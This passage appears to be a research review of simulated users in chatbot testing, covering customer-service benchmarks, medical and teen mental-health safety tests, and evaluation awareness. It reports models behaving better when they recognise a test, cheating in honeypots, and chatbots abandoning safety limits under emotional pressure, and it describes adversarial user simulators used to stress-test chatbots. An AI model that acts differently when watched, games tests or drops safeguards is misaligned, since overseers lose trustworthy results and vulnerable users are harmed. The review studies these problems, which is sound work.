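| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The simulator became less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and used less emotional language, despite the instruction to show frustration. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A different prompt might do better, but this result shows that a developer can correct the most visible fault and get a worse estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

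Changing the simulated customer's prompt in *Lost in Simulation* also had mixed effects. Asking the customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points and raised it for Standard American English speakers by 2.4. Giving the customer a typical name and city from the participant's country reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenyans by 8.6. Some of these effects may be noise, because the researchers re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after each change, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level with the politeness prompt.

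Some τ-bench tasks describe the customer's mood in strong terms, and *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models overact these descriptions. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 added stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. Removing such descriptions from the retail tasks raised the agent's success rate from 60.5% to 77.2% when GPT-4o played the customer, but only from 49.1% to 50.9% when GPT-5-mini did. The same description can therefore produce an easy or a difficult customer, depending on which model plays it.

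### Models trained to be users

Most language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which may be why they are so cooperative when they play customers. Some researchers have therefore trained models on the human side of conversations or on other examples of humanlike behavior. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these models, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the similarity index, below the best general-purpose models. One of them, UserLM-8B, gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

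The agent succeeded less often with all four models than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, though it could look like a realistic lack of cooperation. The four models are small, and nobody had trained them on customers like these, so their results are weak evidence against training a larger model on conversations from the service it will test.

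### Profiles taken from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues instead took their simulated users' habits from real people. They had GPT-4o write a profile of each of 7,275 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Each profile consists mainly of commands with examples from the person's messages. One command says to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and the examples show the simulator how much to do this.

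To test the profiles, the researchers recreated 600 real conversations with and without them. They first removed any examples that came from the conversation they were recreating. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects, including mood, writing style and pacing. With the profiles, the match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

One of the five, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time either way. The average across the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, a bigger improvement, but two thirds of the comparisons still didn't match. It is hard to judge how bad that is without knowing how often real people's writing would match their own, because the same person might not write the same way twice. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played the users and judged the results, so its judgments may be biased toward its own way of portraying people.

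*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) instead compares whole sets of real and simulated conversations on eight properties, including length, emotion and errors. This method is better suited to estimating a harm rate, which doesn't require each simulated conversation to match a real one.

When Zhu and colleagues gave the profiles to simulated τ-bench customers, the agent's average success fell by 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the retail tasks. A drop is plausible, but they didn't have people do the tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the lower figures were more accurate. The effect also varied widely. The largest fall (15.5 points) and the largest rise (7.3) occurred with the same model in different sets of tasks.

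The profiles were more useful for finding failures. One customer with a terse style asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and it canceled four instead of two. Real customers write like that, so this is good evidence of a fault that could hurt someone. Another failure is better evidence about the simulator than about the agent. The task told the customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without canceling, but a customer with a hesitant, agreeable profile accepted the cancellation at the first opportunity.

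WildChat's users are mostly young and well educated, and only 38 of the profiles belong to people aged 55 or over. Much of the demographic information is also guessed. When the researchers checked a sample of the ages their software had inferred, 55.6% were right. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) takes a similar approach but learns a numerical summary of each user's behavior, which it can use to copy existing users or generate new ones. That could add variety, but users generated from young people's conversations are unlikely to represent older people well.

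### Testing with a deliberately bad assistant

A simulator that copies old conversations, like a recorded pedestrian, may react wrongly when the agent changes. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues at Google built two shopping assistants, a helpful one and a bad one that misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched a degraded catalog. They had 897 paid participants hold 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant, and afterwards asked the participants how they had felt at each turn.

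The simulated shoppers were of three kinds, all built from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations. For the main test, the second and third kinds learned only from human conversations with the good assistant, then shopped with the bad one.

Both simulated shoppers that had learned from real conversations became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a shorter account of the work, that the simulated shopper given only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. This is the best evidence so far that learning from real conversations helps a simulator react realistically to a new agent.

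The test covered only one type of bad assistant, and people reacted to it fairly mildly. Their average frustration score rose from 0.06 to 0.16, and the drop in accepted recommendations wasn't statistically significant. The researchers used a language model to judge how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. Its judgments of real shoppers correlated only weakly with those shoppers' own reports, though human observers did no better. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants.

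None of the three simulators could pass for human. A model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler program that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. By contrast, separate groups of people behaved in statistically indistinguishable ways. But a detector can succeed by detecting flawless grammar, which may not affect what the assistant does. Meshi and Goldman say it is still unknown how much realism is needed to train a good assistant.

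### When a different agent gets a different user

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that comparing two agents with the same simulated users, though it looks like a randomized trial, is often closer to an observational study, in which different kinds of people choose different treatments.

If the prompt describes the user only as a 30-year-old man, the language model may invent a background for him that fits the health coach he is talking to. To keep the conversation coherent, it may make him a serious athlete when the coach discusses exercise in technical terms and a casual exerciser when the coach discusses it in general terms. A real man would have the same exercise history whichever coach he got.

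This can create a difference between two equally good coaches. Say athletes would give either coach 6 out of 10 and casual exercisers would give either one 8. If the technical coach turns 80% of simulated users into athletes and the general coach only 30%, their average ratings are:

technical coach: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4

general coach: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

The general coach scores a full point higher only because it had easier users. The same bias could distort a safety comparison if a blunt chatbot made its simulated users tougher and a gentle one made its users more fragile, and running more simulations would not correct it.

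Lin and colleagues check for this drift by asking simulated users about things the agent couldn't have changed, such as their race, their citizenship or whether they had already heard of a book. If the answers differ depending on which agent the users talked to, the agents were talking to different simulated people. The researchers tested six language models as users who discussed a book or a film with an agent that either praised or criticized it. Most of the models drifted substantially, though two of the smaller and older ones drifted very little when discussing films. A language model that is better at inferring what kind of person would be having a conversation may drift more.

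The proposed repair is to ask the simulated user for more details about itself, then add them to its prompt before it interacts with either agent. Details closely related to the comparison, such as reading habits in a test about books, often reduced the drift, but general details could increase it. In a separate test with opinion surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift in several models before more specific details reduced it. The estimated effect of the agent usually stabilized after a few rounds, but without a human trial nobody knows whether the estimate is correct.

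Simulated users can also change during a single long conversation, whichever agent they are talking to. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested five kinds of reminder on simulated people with ADHD. All five slowed the loss of the original personality without stopping it. The most effective kind, a reminder about the specific behavior that had faded, cut the later decline by 87%.

### The case for using simulators anyway

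Testing with people is slow and expensive. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed about 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so testing each version of an agent on all of τ-bench would take around 25 hours of people's time. A developer who changes the agent daily can't do that, but can run every task overnight with simulated customers and investigate any sudden drop in performance. Despite their criticisms, Zhou and colleagues consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons.

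Simulators also make fewer outright mistakes than they used to. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, had annotators look for errors by the simulated customer, such as contradicting its own goal. They found errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. The errors made success impossible in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations, compared with 6% of conversations in the new telecom tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found such errors in 4 of 194 conversations.

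Reducing a simulated customer's errors makes the test fairer to the agent but doesn't make the customer more realistic, because real customers make mistakes too and were usually at fault when the human conversations failed. A simulated user's mistakes can also help the agent. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated users who took shortcuts that broke their instructions but still led the agent to the correct result. With one weak model playing the user, the false positive rate, which counts flawed conversations that still passed, reached 64.7%.

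The case for simulators is strongest when a developer only needs to know which of two agents is better. Neither of the main studies tested whether simulators get such rankings right, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five simulators they tried ranked in largely the same order by similarity to people, but no people talked to Gemini.

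One recommendation is to use simulated users to compare agents across many tasks, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The human conversations can also help correct the simulated success rates. Customer-service results may not carry over to medical or mental-health chatbots, which need their own comparisons between simulated and real users.

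## Simulated patients and vulnerable users in chatbot safety tests

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models' medical advice in a trial with people, then repeated the trial with language models playing the people.

### One medical trial, run twice

The 1,298 participants were adults in the United Kingdom, and each worked through one or two of ten written scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

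Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group gave 600 responses.

In the second version, a language model received the scenario and the same two questions and had to consult one of the chatbots before answering. Each combination of chatbot and scenario ran ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

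| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means it did so in a little under half of its responses. A developer who compared that rate with the simulated patients' 60.7% would have concluded that the chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them, when the chatbots made real people worse at it.

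The simulated patients chose the right action about as often as the chatbots did alone, so having to hold a conversation did not seem to lower their accuracy.

A simulator that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. To test this, the researchers plotted people's scores on each scenario against the simulated patients' scores and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people also tended to score ten points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three chatbots were −0.17, −0.01 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict the human ones. For choosing an action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, so a modest relationship is possible for either task.

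The slopes for choosing an action may also understate the agreement between simulated patients and people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. If people's scores covered a narrower range than 0 to 100%, the slope would be well below 1 even if both sets of scores ranked the scenarios in the same order. But such uniform behavior is itself a fault, because ten repeats of a scenario gave the researchers little more information than one would have, and would not show a developer that people given the same scenario disagree about what to do.

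Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using a chatbot. In several cases, a chatbot correctly answered more than 80% of the licensing-exam questions on a scenario's topic, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

### Where people lost the right answer

The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the whole scenario. In conversations with people, they mentioned one 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the chatbot. People included one in their final answer only about a third of the time. The larger drop was therefore between what the chatbots mentioned and what people answered.

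The first loss came largely from symptoms that people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what else the chatbot could suggest.

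The second loss came from people choosing badly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The chatbots were also at fault. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

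A simulated patient is unlikely to make the same mistakes. It has the full scenario in its prompt and, like the simulated customers in τ-bench, probably reveals more of it than a person would. It also doesn't skim the chatbot's reply.

The human participants were also stand-ins for patients, since none of them had the headache and they learned their symptoms from a page. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and leave out more. Even so, the human participants were presumably much closer to real patients than the simulated ones were.

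All three chatbots are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will do better. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, might prevent some of the first loss. Preventing the second would probably require clearer recommendations.

### Clinicians' ratings of realism

Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal teenagers to untested chatbots, so they rely heavily on simulated users to test the safety of mental-health conversations. Without such a trial to compare against, they need another reason to trust the simulated users. The most common one is that clinicians find them realistic.

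In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. To help choose the language model that played the teenagers, four clinicians read five conversations from each of two candidates and gave each candidate 12 ratings. GPT-5.6 Terra got the top rating, "very realistic", 7 times, and GPT-5.4 Mini got it 4 times. Two equally realistic simulators would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. The choice may not matter much, since nearly all the other ratings were "mostly realistic". But no teenagers checked the simulated teenagers' replies, and clinicians mostly know how teenagers talk to clinicians, which may differ from how they talk to chatbots.

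Other tests report similar ratings. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, which simulates people with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or depression. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients with alcohol use disorder talked to chatbot therapists. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated patients with a range of mental-health conditions.

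| Study | Raters | What they rated | Average realism, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues (2025) | 15 clinicians | Conversations | 4.1 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | Single exchanges | 4.15 |
| Steenstra and colleagues | 6 professionals, 3 students | Transcripts and patient profiles | 3.77 |
| Li and colleagues | 30 professionals and trainees | Their own 15-minute interviews | 4.60 |

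Expert readers are good at catching obvious faults. One of Steenstra and colleagues' raters complained of a patient who talked like "a dramatic Disney movie", and another complained of a session in which patient and therapist got stuck exchanging metaphors. VERA-MH's developers found early on that their simulated users were too direct and forthcoming, and kept revising them.

A high rating is much weaker evidence of how often a chatbot fails than of whether it can fail. In SIM-VAIL, doctors judged whether they could imagine a real person sending the message to a chatbot. If they could, the message is a fair way to show that a failure can occur. But suppose ten simulated patients with a severe headache all mention a stiff neck in their first message, when half of real patients would forget to. A doctor could find each conversation convincing, but together the ten would make the chatbot look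 better than it is, and nobody rating them one at a time would notice.

The raters also had no messages from real users to rate alongside the simulated ones, so it is hard to say whether 4.15 is a good score. Real people write odd things to chatbots, and doctors might rate real messages at about 4 too.

The most direct evidence on whether realistic simulated patients help predict harm comes from the actors who have long played patients in medical schools. These actors are about as lifelike as a simulated patient can be, but Steenstra and colleagues report that no study has shown that assessments with them can detect or predict harm caused by treatment. The researchers cite this as a reason not to have people play patients in chatbot tests, since a person playing a patient can't be harmed by the therapy. A language model can't be harmed by it either, so the objection applies at least as strongly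 to their own simulated patients.

Bean and colleagues' result shows that a simulation can use the same scenarios, questions and chatbots as a human trial and still not predict its outcome. It doesn't settle how faithful simulated patients must be, because nobody rated these ones for realism. Their prompt was also fairly simple, and a more careful one with instructions to leave things out might have brought their scores closer to people's.

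Most mental-health tests also score only the chatbot's reply. A chatbot can get full marks for giving a suicidal person a crisis line number, whether or not a real person would call it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, about half of the chatbots' correct suggestions made no difference to people's answers, so a test that scored only the chatbots' replies would have reported about twice as many successes.

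### Checking a patient against its own profile

Steenstra and colleagues based their 15 patients on a survey of 1,484 Americans with alcohol dependence, which had identified five types of drinker. They simulated each type at three stages of readiness to change. Each profile included scores from 1 to 5 for ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving.

Each simulated patient then filled in standard clinical questionnaires. The answers matched the profiles closely, with correlations of 0.97 for hopelessness and 0.997 for the severity of the drinking problem. The patients also matched their profiles perfectly on name and age. But each patient had its complete profile and scores available as it answered, and a language model that has just read that its hopelessness is 4 out of 5 should give hopeless answers.

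This check is closer to verification than to validation, because its result doesn't depend on whether anyone like the simulated patient has ever existed. It is still worth doing because it can reveal faults. For example, simulated patients often fell into the wrong severity category for depression, although they ranked in roughly the right order.

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, ran a similar check with better source material. They tested a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant, using simulated patients whose medical histories were built from the health records of 58,446 people with major depression. In 500 conversations, the simulated patients conveyed 96.6% of 8,210 medical details accurately. The check can't show whether real patients would remember those details or mention them.

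### Simulating the psychology behind the words

A simulator could be more trustworthy if it correctly modeled the causes of people's behavior. It might then respond as real people would to a chatbot that nobody had tried on people.

Steenstra and colleagues' simulated patients produce each reply in five steps. The patient interprets the therapist's message in light of its beliefs, updates its ten scores, explains the change to itself, picks a way of coping and writes an answer. After the session, a language model writes the patient's diary for the following week and decides whether anything went wrong, with options that include relapse, dropping out of therapy and suicide.

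The raters gave these diaries their highest score, 4.27 out of 5. One rater called a simulated suicide attempt after a harmful session very realistic. But a story about relapse after a harsh session is equally believable whether relapse follows 5% or 50% of such sessions. The number of relapses in this test depends on how readily the language model writes one, so it can't be used to estimate how many real drinkers a chatbot would harm.

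As a check, the researchers included a chatbot instructed to be cruel, which told patients they were selfish and would never change. Every simulated patient quit after the first session. This shows that the simulation reacts to gross mistreatment, but it is a weak test because the chatbots that companies want to compare are all designed to help. A more informative test would put the simulated patients through a treatment already tested in a trial with real drinkers and see whether they reproduce its results.

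Li and colleagues represent each patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviors, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. For instance, anxiety may stop a patient from talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes her more anxious. Some links start out hidden because patients don't always recognize them, but the conversation can activate them.

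They started from 516 published psychotherapy cases and used GPT-5 to expand them into 3,096 patient profiles. They trained one model, the Observer, to draw a network from a profile, and a second, the Actor, to talk like the patient. During training, the Actor scored higher if the Observer could redraw the Actor's original network from its conversation.

Success at this means that the Actor has learned to express the network in conversation, even if the network is wrong about the patient. Li and colleagues make much the same point, and add that even if clinicians find the simulated patients realistic, the networks may not match what drives real patients. They call for checks against records of real people's interactions over time.

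Their own ratings show why such data are needed. SimAI had the highest average rating for authenticity of the four simulators in the study, but it scored only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others. The researchers suggest that more varied behavior may look inconsistent to a rater. They may well be right, since real patients also contradict themselves, but ratings alone can't show how inconsistent a simulated patient should be.

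In a trial application of SimAI, 42 simulated users held long conversations with three chatbots. The chatbots' failures included agreeing with harmful reasoning and giving bad advice, and were similar to those found when psychologists played the users. The similarity is reasonable support for using SimAI to look for failures, but weaker support for the risk scores, because the psychologists and the simulator may share the same idea of what a vulnerable user says.

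### Simulated users built to cause trouble

SIM-VAIL's developers don't claim that their simulated users are typical. They combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan, and ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots. They instructed the model playing the user to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure. A conversation ended when that model rated the attempt a success, or after ten turns.

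Weilnhammer and colleagues say they designed the profiles as a stress test, not as "empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". That is a sound justification for a test meant to find failures, and the doctors' ratings fit it well. The chatbots behaved significantly better with simulated users who had no psychological vulnerability, so the failures weren't simply how these chatbots treat everyone.

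The results are harder to accept as a "risk floor" for conversations between people and chatbots. The test probably missed some kinds of failure, so its list of failures is a minimum. But a user who is trying to make the chatbot fail may well succeed more often than one who isn't. The average risk across the 810 conversations could therefore be higher than the risk real users face, in which case it would not be a floor.

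The scores also depend on the models that run the test. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means no concerning behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 when Anthropic's models played the user and judged the replies. When OpenAI's GPT-5 did both jobs, Claude scored 1.9. That is still better than the runner-up's 3.02 in the first test, so Claude probably deserves first place. But the researchers didn't retest the other chatbots with GPT-5, and those chatbots' scores might have risen too.

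### Therapy transcripts and chat logs

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) say in *VERA-MH*, a fuller account of the suicide-risk test, that it is unclear what a realistic simulated user should resemble. Their raters may have been comparing the conversations with talk therapy, which clinicians know best. People are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A simulated user who opens up slowly and politely could therefore seem realistic to a clinician while behaving unlike most people who talk to chatbots.

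VERA-MH now has 100 user profiles. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. Software then assigned the other characteristics, such as age, money worries and social isolation, randomly and independently of one another, and clinicians checked the result. The profiles cover a good range of combinations, but in real people these characteristics tend to go together. Nobody chose the split of risk levels to match a chatbot's actual users either, so a chatbot's overall score describes only how it did with these 100 profiles.

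Logs of real conversations with chatbots would make a better standard than therapy transcripts, and companies have plenty of them. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. VERA-MH's scoring works separately from its simulation, so a company could already apply it to real conversations, with suitable privacy protections. The company could then check whether the same chatbot fails about as often with real people at high risk as with simulated ones. None of the mental-health tests described above made this comparison.

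Chat logs rarely show what happened after the person closed the app, so researchers can use them to check a simulated user's messages more easily than a claim about harm. As with recorded pedestrians, a simulated user that matches the logs may not match real users once the chatbot changes.

### Changing one reply at a time

In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, or 24.9% when a prompt told them that the user was a teenager and asked them to put safety first. Each scenario has about nine versions on average, and a chatbot fails a safety criterion if it fails in any of them, so these rates are not the share of conversations that go wrong. Adding more versions would raise the failure rate even if the chatbot stayed the same. For example, a chatbot that failed in each of nine versions 10% of the time, independently, would fail at least once in 61% of scenarios.

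The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy. In one set, Mock and colleagues ran a conversation until the chatbot refused a request or set some other limit. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy she accepted the limit, and in another she pushed back and used emotional pressure to keep asking. The table shows how many percentage points higher the failure rate was when she pushed back.

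| What the chatbot should not do | No added prompt | Prompt about teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with dangerous substance use | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnose a mental-health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Give personal advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnose a physical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Without the added prompt, pushing back raised failures on the first three criteria for more than 80% of the chatbots. Declining outside help had an even larger effect on one criterion, raising failures to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

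These differences don't depend on how many real teenagers push back. Both copies share the scenario and the conversation up to that point, so an error in the simulated teenager's earlier messages affects both. The shared history also avoids much of the problem that Lin and colleagues identified, in which a language model invents a different user for each chatbot. When chatbots from several companies all give way under pressure, we can reasonably conclude that pressure weakens their limits.

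The chatbots' saved reasoning supports this. In 6% of the cases that Mock and colleagues examined, a chatbot identified a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the safety criteria required, nearly always because the teenager had already refused. One chatbot wrote that it would not push crisis resources because the user didn't want to tell anyone or call anywhere.

A developer who learned from real conversations how often teenagers push back could combine that with the simulated results. Suppose that in simulation a chatbot gives a diagnosis 20% of the time when the teenager accepts its limit and 32% of the time when she pushes back. If one in ten real teenagers pushes back, the overall rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 32% = 21.2%. If six in ten do, it is 27.2%. This assumes that the 20% and 32% would hold for real teenagers, which is a much stronger assumption than that the rate is higher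 when they push back.

The effect sizes are uncertain. A teenager who accepts a limit may drop the subject, while one who pushes back gives the chatbot more chances to fail, so some of the increase may come simply from asking again. A simulated teenager may also be more persistent than a real one, who might close the app. The comparison includes only conversations in which the chatbot first set a limit. A chatbot that offers a diagnosis as soon as anyone asks has no limit to abandon, so a small effect of pushing back doesn't show that a chatbot is safe.

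Weilnhammer and colleagues used the same approach to find out what drives a conversation towards harm. In each of about 500 conversations, they found the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior. They rewrote the preceding user message to be calmer and had the chatbot answer it. They also had the chatbot answer the original message again, because a reply picked for its bad score would probably look better on a second try. The calmer message led to a clearly safer reply.

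In a second experiment, the user's message stayed the same, but a safer reply replaced the chatbot's bad one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged 0.41 points lower than in the original version. The improvement was small but showed no significant sign of fading. A developer could use this result to argue for catching bad replies early, even without knowing how common such conversations are.

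Shawon and colleagues varied the health literacy of their simulated patients. A patient with limited health literacy might mention a morning pill for her nerves, while a more proficient one would give the drug's name and dose. The antidepressant chatbot's first guess at the medical term was right 47.6% of the time for patients with limited literacy and 81.9% for the most proficient. Vague descriptions are probably harder to interpret, but the size of the 34-point gap depends on the wording a language model generates for people with limited health literacy, and Belli and colleagues warn that simulated users can reproduce stereotypes. Asking a few dozen people with limited health literacy to describe the same medical histories would show how close the simulated wording is to theirs.

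## When the agent can tell that the person is simulated

A chatbot may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Car safety tests don't have this problem, because a hood is as hard when a test head form hits it as when a pedestrian's head does. If a chatbot is more careful when it recognizes a test, it will look safer than it is. This can happen even if the simulated teenager is perfectly realistic, because something else about the scenario may reveal the test. An agent may also take less care if it concludes that no real person is involved, which would make it look less safe than it is.

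### Splitting the gap in two

For a language-model agent, the sim-to-real gap therefore has two parts. The simulated person responds unlike a real one, and the agent treats the simulated person unlike a real one. To separate them, a tester could run the same tasks with real and simulated messages, each with and without signs of a test, such as a line in the prompt that mentions a benchmark. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice at these invented rates:

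| | No signs of a test | Signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 6% | 2% |
| Simulated messages | 3% | 1% |

The rate is 6% in ordinary use and 1% in a typical simulated test, a gap of 5 points. If the tester first removes the signs of a test, the rate rises from 1% to 3%, and switching to real messages then raises it to 6%. In this order, recognition accounts for 2 points and the simulated person for 3. If the tester switches to real messages first, the rate rises from 1% to 2%, and removing the signs then raises it to 6%, so the simulated person accounts for 1 point and recognition for 4. The two orders give different results because, in this example, signs of a test make more difference when the messages are real. Reporting all four rates is safest.

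Clues in the simulated person and clues in the setting need different fixes. Making a simulated customer more lifelike won't help much if the agent recognizes the test because the airline she is calling is fictional.

The 3% is the hardest rate to measure in practice, because simulated messages are themselves signs of a test. The agent may recognize that a customer is simulated if she is polite in half her messages and never makes a typing error. The tester would then wrongly attribute some of the effect of that recognition to the simulated person. The τ-bench trials with people can't show how the agent would treat a real customer, because their participants typed into the same fictional shops and airlines as the simulated customers. Both groups were therefore in a test.

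### How often models recognize a test

Researchers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, count how often its reasoning mentions a test, or examine its internal activity. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied GPT-5.2 at OpenAI, and the first two methods gave very different results. They also counted metagaming, or reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

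| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

For the first column, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the finished transcripts, so the results show what the model can detect when asked. They don't show that it was thinking about a test at the time. The copies relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of these tests gave the model a task instead of simulating a customer or patient, so the near-perfect detection rates may not apply to conversations with simulated people. The 5.4% for real conversations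 came largely from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of audit transcripts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an OpenAI training run in which the rate of such remarks rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. These counts can be misleading, though. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

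Anthropic reported a measure based on internal activity for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted only what the model said.

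OpenAI's models show the same trend. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. His inference goes well beyond the evidence, but a tester would be unwise to assume that a current model hasn't noticed it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

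### Whether recognition changes behavior

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The size of its effect in the newest models is less clear. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts in which recognition shaped a choice, and cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

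In one small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a honeypot, a test environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%.

The added line could have reminded the model to behave well, whether or not it changed the model's beliefs about being tested. Fable 5.1's small change counts against this, but not decisively, because the newer model may take hints better. Testing a second line that asked for honest work without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only one environment, which had no simulated person in it, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

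Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across all of peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws. If it mainly avoids traps it can recognize, a developer who looked only at the honeypots would overestimate how much it had improved.

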